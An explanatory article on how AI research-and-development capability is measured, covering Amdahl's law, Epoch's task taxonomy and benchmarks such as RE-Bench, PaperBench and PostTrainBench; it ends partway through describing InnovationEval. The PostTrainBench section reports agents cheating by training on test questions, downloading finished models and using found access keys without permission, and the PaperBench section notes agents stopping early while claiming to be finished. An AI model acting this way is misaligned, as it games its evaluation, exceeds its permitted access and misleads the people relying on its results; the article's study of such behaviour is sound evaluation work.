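# Measuring AI research and development capability across multiple benchmarks

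## What AI research capability is and which parts it has

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building better AI: collecting data, writing and debugging code, running training experiments, interpreting results and choosing what to try next. AI R&D capability is how well an AI system performs those tasks. The idea that machines might do this work dates back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". The capability became something to measure once AI companies began handing parts of their research to their own models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. It found that the leading companies already use their best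 models to help build the next ones, often before the public has access to them. The companies intend to go much further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

Developers measure this capability because they need to know whether human review still keeps up with what AI systems produce, and whether a new model calls for stronger safeguards. Governments have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. Outside evaluators check the developers' claims. According to Toner and colleagues, the underlying worries are that people may lose the ability to understand and control research done by AI systems, and that everyone will have less time to react to the results if that research speeds up.

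### A training script as an example

In a hypothetical example, a script takes 60 minutes to train a language model on one machine, and an engineer asks an AI agent to make the script faster without making the model worse.

The *model* is the trained network. On its own, it can only produce text, so it cannot open or run the script. The *scaffold*, which some sources call a harness, is the software that lets the model act. It includes prompts, tools such as a file editor and a terminal, memory, and a loop that returns each result to the model and prompts it for the next step. A named model and its scaffold form a *system*. A test always scores a system, even when the headline mentions only the model.

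Suppose the agent cuts the script's running time to 30 minutes. How good that result is depends on the *setup*, meaning the conditions of the run. These include how many hours the agent had, what hardware it ran on, how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) it could use, how many attempts it had, and whether safety filters that might block some requests were on. Halving the time in a single two-hour attempt is a different achievement from halving it in the best of twenty attempts.

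One script is one task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here the rule might award points for minutes saved and give zero if the trained model's error rises above a stated limit. The limit is essential because the easiest way to speed up training is to train less. Suppose the evaluators find that some agents beat the rule by copying a finished model from elsewhere on the disk. When they repair the scoring code, the benchmark has a new *test version*. Scores from before and after the repair are different measurements, although both carry the benchmark's name.

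The last part is a *human reference*, which is a set of scores from people on the same tasks, with their time and resources stated. Suppose five engineers each spend eight hours on the script and their median result is 20 minutes. The agent's result of 30 minutes looks weak by comparison, but a company might still prefer the agent if it needed only 40 minutes of work to get there. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that the gap between people and AI varies with the people's expertise, so evaluators should state it. They add that human performance is harder to reproduce than AI performance, which makes comparisons over the years unreliable.

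### Capability, automation and acceleration

*Capability* is what a system can do in a test. *Automation* is the share of AI research work that AI actually does. *Acceleration* is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. Writers on AI progress often conflate the three, using benchmark scores as evidence about the speed of research. Test scores are evidence of capability, while work records and surveys are evidence of automation. Measuring acceleration requires a trend in what research produces, such as the computing power ("compute") needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

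The training script shows how capability can rise while research speeds up only a little. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 20 of which are spent making the training code fast. If a new system does that part ten times faster than the engineers did, the 20 hours shrink to 2 and the project takes 82 hours, so the team moves 1.22 times as fast as before. Even if the system did its part instantly, the project would still take 80 hours, so no further gain on the benchmark could raise the speed-up above 1.25.

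The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest as it was, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

As *s* grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *p*). The limit is 1.25 when *p* is 0.2 and 2 when *p* is 0.5. AI has to take on nine tenths of the work before a tenfold speed-up is possible even in principle. Acceleration therefore depends more on how much of the work a system can do than on how well it does any one part, which is a good reason to divide the work into parts before measuring anything.

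Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has encountered this in practice. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's figures are roughly consistent with this. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026. The company's internal version of a broad capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with an outside estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two rates cover different periods, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of a speed-up, but it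 is far smaller than a doubling.

A high score does not guarantee automation either. Staff have to trust a system, check its output and fit it into code that only they know, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial of six models on real tasks from the research institute's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index.

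AI research can accelerate for reasons other than automation. OpenAI reports that its progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) sped up steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. AI could also speed up research substantially while people still do some of the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that a risk report by Anthropic missed this possibility.

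Amdahl's law also assumes that the other 80 hours stay as they are, which many people in the field reject. Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop kept talking past each other because they pictured the process differently. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of the work, with each gain helping to remove the next bottleneck, until research ran hundreds of times faster. Others accepted the growing share but thought the scientific returns would run out, so capabilities would level off early even in a highly automated laboratory. A third group expected a few tasks that are hard to automate to limit the overall pace, as in the example above. In a fourth view, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, and researchers stay central even if the pace becomes very fast.

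The main question is whether the tasks humans still do resemble the ones AI already does. If they do, automating more of them should speed up the automation of the rest. If AI has simply taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, fast progress on those only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Both sceptics and optimists can explain awkward evidence in their own terms. When models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a limit on general intelligence, and an optimist sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. A rising benchmark score is consistent with all four pictures, so it isn't proof of any of them.

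### Dividing the work into parts

The simplest way to divide AI research capability is by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and fix what breaks. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which ideas came quickly and implementing them took most of the time.

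O\*NET, a US database that labour economists commonly use, describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, but it is too coarse to help much in measuring AI research capability. The first task it lists for the job closest to AI researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore wrote a task list specifically for AI research and development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

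All six turn up in the case of the training script:

- Decide: someone judges that training speed is worth a week of anyone's time.
- Design: someone chooses what to change and how to test the change.
- Build: someone writes the new code.
- Run: someone watches the long training job that tries it out, and rescues it when a machine fails.
- Analyze: someone works out whether the speed-up is real and would hold for a larger model.
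- Communicate: someone writes it up so that other teams can use it.

The benchmark in the example tests Build and a little of Design. Even from a perfect score, evaluators would learn almost nothing about an agent's ability in the other four phases.

Each phase has subdivisions. The Run phase, for instance, contains monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. The list splits a task further where AI might automate its pieces at very different times, and it goes into more detail where the work takes research "taste", because people disagree most about that. Arranging the list by stage of training was considered but dropped, because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under every stage.

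They then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below illustrates the levels with the training script and is not part of Epoch's scale.

| Level | What AI contributes | The training script at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The engineer works alone |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as lookups or polishing text | The engineer asks what a setting does |
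| 2 | Assists: real speed-ups on parts of the task, with a person driving and reviewing everything | AI drafts a faster way to load the data; the engineer checks every line |
| 3 | Collaborates: large pieces of work under close direction | AI rewrites whole sections on request; the engineer picks them and joins them up |
| 4 | Leads: most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and approving | The engineer asks for a script that runs twice as fast, corrects the agent once and approves the result |
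| 5 | Autonomous: the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices that the script is slow, fixes it and puts the fix to use |

These are levels of automation, not test scores. Company policy might keep a system at level 2 even if it could work at level 4. An average over sixty ratings is also hard to interpret, because nobody has shown that going from level 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5.

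The post describes its ratings as subjective and its list as a first attempt, and Epoch AI notes that it gives the authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. A more serious problem, according to the post, is that future AI systems might make progress by routes very different from human research, in which case a list of what people do today would miss what matters. Even if the differences are smaller, some entries could drop out, since AI systems may have no use for a memo of key takeaways.

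Even so, the list has already been useful. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by these phases and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share in August 2026. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents' unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. A single success rate for "work on training runs" would have hidden that difference.

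### What tests leave out

Measuring capability requires metrics as well as a list of tasks. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, which they group by how the data is collected: experiments, surveys, records of daily operations, and facts about the organisation. Sorting them by what they measure is more useful here.

Two of the fourteen measures are ordinary capability tests. One is the score on AI R&D benchmarks, and the other compares people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, though what they add depends on the rules of the collaboration. The comparison shows the value of oversight if people only review the AI's work, but not if they work on separate pieces in parallel.

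Most of the evidence on automation has to come from inside companies. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how much time AI saves them and what part it played in major decisions, and using software to log how researchers spend their hours. They also suggest tracking the number of researchers, how a company uses its compute, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

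The most direct metric of acceleration is compute efficiency. If reaching a given benchmark score takes half as much compute this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. The remaining metrics concern oversight, such as how many defects go undetected in AI-written work and how often AI systems try to subvert the research they are doing.

Each of these metrics has flaws. Staff can misjudge their own productivity, which is partly why METR gave Anthropic's staff survey little weight. Headcount may rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable at whatever AI cannot yet do. Compute efficiency can improve for reasons unrelated to AI researchers. It also doesn't capture the best achievable score, which may stay at 75% even as the compute needed to score 50% falls every year. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes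 decisions, for example, is much more alarming if defects in AI-written work are also rising.

Chan and colleagues think benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. They point out that real research has vague goals, long time spans, several projects at once and messy feedback, and that benchmarks capture little of this. Test material can leak into training data, and scores change with the scaffold and the task setup. Good systems also soon reach the top of a test, which is then saturated and no longer separates them.

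Toner and colleagues also judge existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring, understanding or forecasting the automation of AI R&D, but they do not conclude that anyone should stop running benchmarks. Benchmarks give detailed, repeatable results early, because a system can usually do a task before a company relies on it to. Records of real use become available later, and companies may not want to share them.

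They mostly object to gaps in what existing benchmarks cover. They divide AI R&D tasks into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. When they wrote in January 2026, several benchmarks existed for engineering and a small number for conducting experiments, but they knew of none for the top two levels. Such tests are hard to build because a realistic one needs working codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and anything public may already be in the training data of the model under test. The gap matters because full automation depends on the top two levels, and evidence about them may not appear until shortly before it happens.

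Researchers have since begun to evaluate open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents tackle the main question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors judge the result. The method has covered only two papers so far, too few to count as a benchmark.

The table below matches Epoch's phases to the kinds of test that could measure them. The entry "none" for choosing directions and proposing ideas is based on the statement by Toner and colleagues. The evidence for "none" is weaker for monitoring and communication, where it means only that the four benchmarks Chan and colleagues name (SWE-Bench, MLE-Bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench) do not test them separately.

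| Part of the work | Kind of test that could measure it | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Decide: choose directions, divide up compute | A whole research campaign, judged by experts | **None** |
| Design: propose ideas and experiments | An open research question with an unpublished answer | **None**; shadow evaluations of two papers |
| Build: write code, prepare data | Fixed tasks with automatic scoring, such as speeding up a script | Several |
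| Run: carry out small experiments | Replication of a published result | A few |
| Run: monitor large training runs | Recordings of real runs, with known faults to catch | **None** |
| Analyze: interpret results | Experimental data with a known correct reading | A few, within tests of whole experiments |
| Communicate: report findings and status | Blind review by researchers who would use the report | **None** |

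## Tests with a fixed target: engineering, optimisation and replication

AI research is easiest to test when evaluators can fix the target before the run starts. In engineering and optimisation tasks, the target is a better number, such as a shorter running time or a lower error. In replication tasks, it is an already published result. In both cases, a program or an AI judge with a checklist can score hundreds of attempts without an expert having to judge each one. Most public benchmarks for AI R&D work like this.

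Their scores come in different units, and the training script from the earlier example shows how much that matters. The script runs for 60 minutes. Suppose the evaluators have written a strong solution of their own that takes 20 minutes, and an agent gets the script down to 30. Reported as a speed-up, the result is 2×. On a normalised scale, where the starting script counts as 0 and the evaluators' solution as 1, it is

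(60 − 30) / (60 − 20) = 0.75

In a competition, the same result would earn a medal or nothing, depending on how many other entrants got below 30 minutes. Under a rubric, a checklist of weighted requirements, the agent might get 60% for writing sound code that runs and lose the rest because its numbers don't match the expected ones.

Suppose a second agent cuts the script's running time to 69 seconds. The speed-up rises from 2× to 52×, but the normalised score rises only from 0.75 to 1.47. The medal can't get better than gold, and the rubric score can't exceed 100%. The second agent will seem 26 times as good as the first to someone who sees only the speed-ups, but about twice as good to someone who sees only the normalised scores.

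### Speeding up code

Anthropic runs a test much like this one whenever it releases a model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster code must still pass the correctness checks that the original passed. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

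Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52× multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not treat it as a real-world training speed-up. If the evaluators in the example had supplied a script that already ran in 15 minutes, the same final program would have scored 13× instead of 52×. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models with each other and with the human figure, and ignoring the absolute multiple.

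The comparison between models is more solid than the comparison with humans. The models all start from the same code and face the same checks, so going from 3× to 52× in under a year is a very large improvement in this particular skill. The human figure is the time a person needs for a modest gain, which doesn't show how far a person could get in a week. The article also doesn't state how many people the figure comes from, or how long Claude had.

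METR's RE-Bench has a much better human reference. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Bench*, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven research engineering tasks, which they call environments. The seven are:

- speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model
- writing a faster kernel (a low-level program for a graphics processor, or GPU)
- repairing a model with a damaged embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers
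- working out from small experiments how best to set up a larger training run
- building a language model from a restricted set of operations
- fine-tuning GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions
- writing a scaffold for a model that solves programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

People and agents work under the same conditions, each with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a way to check the score during the attempt. As in the normalised score above, the starting solution counts as 0 and the evaluators' reference solution as 1. In eight hours, 82% of the expert attempts scored above 0, but only 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

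The first agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, so their results are history. They are still worth knowing, because the winner changed with the time budget:

| Total time per environment | Best agents compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored 4 times as high |
| 8 hours | Humans narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Humans scored twice as high |

The human result for 32 hours is the best of four experts who each worked for eight hours. The agents' time is also divided into separate runs, of which only the best counts. Counting only the best run suits agents with erratic results. In the preprint, Wijk and colleagues report that most agent solutions scored close to 0, but that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did and occasionally found a very good one. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that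 beat those of all nine human experts.

The factor of four at two hours also needs careful interpretation, because it is a ratio of improvements over the starting solution and doesn't show how large they were. Agents scoring 0.04 and people scoring 0.01 would produce the same factor as agents scoring 0.8 and people scoring 0.2.

Wijk and colleagues give reasons why RE-Bench could overstate or understate agents' ability. Its environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and faster feedback, which favours the agents. But an agent's tokens cost very little compared with an expert's time, so comparing them over equal hours understates what a company could get from agents for the same money. The human lead at eight hours may no longer hold. Progress on Anthropic's training-code task, which resembles the first environment, suggests that 2026 systems would do far better,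 but confirming this would require running them on RE-Bench.

### Competitions and published records

MLE-bench compares AI agents with human competitors using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. In each one, the agent gets a dataset and a description of the problem, trains a model and submits predictions. The evaluators then work out where the submission would have placed on the competition's leaderboard. The usual headline figure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal.

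A medal depends on rank, so the score needed to win one varies with the competing teams. Kaggle awards at least bronze to the top 10% of teams in competitions with a thousand or more teams, but to the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. A medal rate also doesn't show how far an agent finished above or below the medal threshold. An agent that just misses bronze in every competition has a medal rate of zero, the same as an agent that never submits anything. A small improvement in the underlying models can therefore raise the rate from zero to a high level.

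MLE-bench compares agents with a large number of human competitors, but the conditions differ. Kaggle teams usually have weeks, while *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) classes MLE-bench among the tests that give agents more than 12 hours per task. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) also describes many Kaggle competitions as dated and relatively simple compared with modern machine learning research. A high medal rate is therefore good evidence that a system can build a working prediction model from a dataset, but weaker evidence that it can help build a language model.

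Current MLE-bench scores may not cover all 75 competitions, so it helps to check which tasks were included. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, lists a 30-task version called MLE-bench-30. A medal rate on those 30 competitions is comparable with one on all 75 only if the 30 are about as hard as the rest.

AIRS-Bench takes its target scores from research papers instead of a leaderboard. Lupidi and colleagues drew 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers, each with a dataset, a metric and the best published score, which they call the human state of the art. The agent's model may have to judge whether one sentence follows from another, predict the properties of molecules or forecast a time series. The agent has 24 hours on one H200 GPU. It gets no starting code and no information about how the record holders got their result.

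Fourteen agents each attempted 20 tasks, with at least ten runs per task. At least one run beat the published record on 4 of the 20 tasks. That count is generous, because each task had at least 140 attempts and one success was enough. Only about 1.6% of the results exceeded the record, and fewer than six runs in ten ended in a valid submission.

The best agent's average normalised score on AIRS-Bench was 0.40. This is not directly comparable with a RE-Bench score, because the two scales have different end points. On AIRS-Bench, 1 is the published record and 0 is the worst result that any agent in the experiment achieved on the task, so adding a worse agent to the comparison can raise the other agents' scores. RE-Bench sets 0 at the starting solution's score, which does not depend on which agents are tested.

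The published records also vary in how hard they are to beat. On SICK, a test where a model has to identify how two sentences relate, the record was 90.5% accuracy, set by a single fine-tuned language model. The winning agent fine-tuned two models, trained a simple third one to combine their outputs, and got 93.1%. On a forecasting task with ride-share data, the record was set by a general forecasting model that had not been fine-tuned on that dataset. An agent beat it with a network trained specifically for the task, cutting the average error from 1.185 to 1.153. Both wins are fair under the rules, but combining models and training on the task's own data are standard techniques, so calling either result a discovery would overstate it.

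Lupidi and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AIRS-Bench was far from saturated. They tested agents running on models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss, which were old or small even then. The leading systems of late 2026 may have much less room to improve on the benchmark.

### Training a small model

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this on their own. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks on which to improve it (28 combinations in all), and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. It can search the web but has to find its own data and write its own training code. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools with the right inputs), creative writing and health advice.

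In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the base model Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python functions, which the model initially got right 0% of the time. The agent found a dataset, filtered out examples that overlapped with the test and started training on about 200,000 examples. This training run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and reached 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples brought the model to 37.3%, after nine hours and twenty minutes in total. The agent spent more than half its time on the badly planned first training run, the kind of mistake that a test of code writing alone would not reveal.

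The agent is scored on how well the model it trains performs on the target benchmark, not on its own answers. The score averages these results over the four base models and then over the seven benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where ordinary post-training gains little.

In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and their developers' official post-trained versions scored 51.1%. The 7.5% baseline exaggerates the agents' gains. Rank and colleagues found that the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, so part of the agents' gains may come from teaching the models that format.

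Scores have risen quickly since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its developer's scaffold. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0% in the paper's own scaffold, compared with 31.7% in Claude Code. The gap between the best agent and the official models has shrunk from 28 points to 12.

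The average hides large differences between targets. These are three of the seven, with figures from *TrainExplorer*:

| Target benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official versions |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 94.4% | 85.0% |
| Creative writing | 26.4% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.5% | 29.2% |

Agents already beat the official versions where the answers have a strict format and are easy to check, but they remain far behind in creative writing and difficult mathematics. Average scores can conceal large differences on individual tasks. Kimi K3, another model in the same comparison, averaged 32.0%, almost as much as Claude Opus 4.8, but scored only 9.7% on function calling against 47.1% for Opus.

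The official versions are an imperfect human reference. Their developers had teams of experts and far more computing power than one GPU for ten hours, which puts the agents at a disadvantage. But the developers were also building general-purpose assistants, while an agent can focus on one benchmark and let everything else get worse. Rank and colleagues make both points. The 51.1% is a useful reference point, but it doesn't show what a person could do with the same ten hours.

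Agents can also cheat to reach a fixed target. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and downloading a finished model instead of training their own. Some agents also used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. An AI judge checks each run for test data in the training set and for swapped models, and any run it flags gets the base model's score. The headline figure therefore depends partly on how much cheating the judge catches.

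### Repeating published research

There are two kinds of replication test, and they differ greatly in how much the agent has to do. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun them to reproduce the results. The benchmark has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and the score is the share of tasks that the agent gets right. The target is the published result, and there is no comparison with people working under a time limit.

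CORE-Bench went from hard to saturated faster than any other test in this section. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions have errors or no valid answer. Saturating CORE-Bench shows that the leading systems can get someone else's research code to run. This is a routine and often tedious part of research, but it is only the first step towards changing the code or judging whether the result is any good.

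PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether an agent can replicate a paper without the original code. It uses 20 papers presented at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent gets the text of a paper with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code needed to reproduce the experiments. The agent may browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs for breaking this rule.

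After the attempt, the evaluators copy the agent's code to a fresh machine and run it there, so that results typed in by hand don't count. They then grade it against a rubric written with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree whose main branches are the paper's main contributions. These divide into smaller and smaller requirements until each one can be graded pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements in total, covering whether the right code exists, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it, and the score at the top is the replication score.

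A small example shows what a rubric percentage does and doesn't mean. Suppose a paper has two findings, and the first has twice the weight of the second. For the first finding, the agent writes the right code (weight 1) and runs it (weight 1), but its results don't match the paper's (weight 2). It never starts on the second finding. The first branch gets 2/4, or 0.5, and the second gets 0, so the replication score is

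(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 33%

The agent scores 33% without having replicated anything. Starace and colleagues sensibly chose to give partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as systems improve, but this means that a score of 33% does not show that a third of the findings were replicated.

The grader is also an AI model, because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. Starace and colleagues compared several AI judges with human graders on a separate set of attempts. The one they chose, based on o3-mini, agreed with the humans on 83% of the individual requirements and cost about $66 per paper. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed passes and false passes, was also 0.83. Errors on single requirements partly cancel out over a long rubric, unless the judge is consistently too generous or too strict.

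In the first tests, agents had up to 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming to have finished or to be stuck. The agents' code was allowed to run for 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that many agents never ran the papers' larger experiments. Scores also depend on the scaffold, and o1's nearly doubled with a scaffold that did not let it stop early.

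To set a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with full data, the best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. As on RE-Bench, the agent led at first. It made most of its progress in the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours.

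This comparison favours the humans because they worked on the papers they felt most confident about, only the best of three attempts counted, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The 41.4% is therefore the result of a strong researcher with 2025 tools rather than a typical one working alone. A score of 100% is far above an ordinary human level. Even the papers' original code would not get full marks, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

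All the models in that first round are now well behind the frontier. OpenAI still uses a reduced version of PaperBench, listed in its GPT-5.2-Codex system card as having ten papers. As with MLE-bench-30, a score on this version, which has half the papers, is not directly comparable with the original 21.0%.

### What a high score leaves open

Some of the best evidence that these skills are separate comes from within single benchmarks. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the agent's code without running it. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between its two sets of scores was only 0.48, so how good the code looked to the judge only weakly predicted whether the experiments would work.

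On AIRS-Bench too, a less reliable agent outscored the most reliable one. The most reliable agent made a valid submission in 91% of its runs and had an average normalised score of 0.30, while the other did so in 80% and scored 0.40.

The case that these benchmarks test different skills rests more on the content of their tasks than on their scores. An agent can saturate CORE-Bench without writing an experiment from scratch. Speeding up a training script 52× involves no choice of training data, whereas post-training is almost entirely a matter of choosing it. Winning a Kaggle gold medal doesn't require understanding a research paper. The scores may still rise together as models improve, because general skill at coding and at working for hours without losing track helps with all the tests. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same systems on all seven tests under the same conditions,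 but the published results mostly come from different models in different years.

A reader judging a claim about AI R&D capability first needs to know the score's unit and human reference. The table lists both for each test, along with the budget and results.

| Test and task | Unit of score | Budget | Human reference | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task: make training code faster | Speed-up over the starting code | Not stated for Claude | 4× in 4–8 hours | About 3× (May 2025); about 52× (April 2026) |
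| RE-Bench: 7 research engineering tasks | Normalised: 0 = starting solution, 1 = reference solution | 2 to 32 hours in total, 1–6 H100 GPUs | 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts | History (2024 models): agents ahead at 2 hours, humans at 8 and 32. Standing in 2026 unclear |
| MLE-bench: 75 Kaggle competitions | Share of competitions with a medal | More than 12 hours per task | Competition leaderboards | Standing in 2026 unclear; OpenAI uses a 30-task version |
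| AIRS-Bench: 20 tasks from recent papers | Normalised: 0 = worst agent result, 1 = published record | 24 hours, one H200 GPU | Best published scores | Record beaten on 4 tasks of 20; best average 0.40 (February 2026, older or small models) |
| PostTrainBench: post-train a small model | Trained model's weighted average score | 10 hours, one H100 GPU | Official versions: 51.1% | 23.2% (March 2026); 39.0% in *TrainExplorer* |
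| CORE-Bench: rerun published code | Share of tasks correct | 1–12 hours per task | None under test conditions | History: about 20% (2024). Saturated fifteen months later |
| PaperBench: replicate 20 papers from scratch | Weighted share of rubric requirements met | No fixed limit; 12 hours in the first tests | 41.4% after 48 hours, best of three, on 3 papers | 21.0% (2025). Standing in 2026 unclear; OpenAI uses a 10-paper version |

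## Tests of open-ended research and records of real laboratory work

An engineer who asks an agent for a faster training script has already made the main research decisions. She has chosen to work on speed, picked running time as the measure and set a limit on error. If she instead asks why the trained model forgets facts from early in its training, the agent has to decide which explanations to test and what evidence would distinguish them. It also has to notice when an explanation has failed and try another. Nobody knows the answer yet, so a program can't check these decisions against it.

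Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that tests with a fixed target don't require an agent to decide which question to ask or when to start over. An agent can raise its score on these tests by trying variations and keeping the ones that help, but this method doesn't help it make those decisions.

### Setting a question with no known answer

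The most obvious test is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Intology reported that ACL, a major conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped to prepare the manuscript.

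Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance weak evidence. Developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. Reviewers also often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

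Their alternative is the shadow evaluation, in which an agent attempts the research question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has drifted from what a prediction model was built to handle. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. Each had five days, which the evaluators later extended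 to six. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the paper on tables scored 1 ("Strong Reject").

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is less open, because the agent knows which number it has to raise. But it has to invent a method it has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The evaluators chose a published post-training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong older method to improve on. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the computing budget of a PostTrainBench run.

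The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent matched:

(agent's result − older method's result) / (SDPO's result − older method's result)

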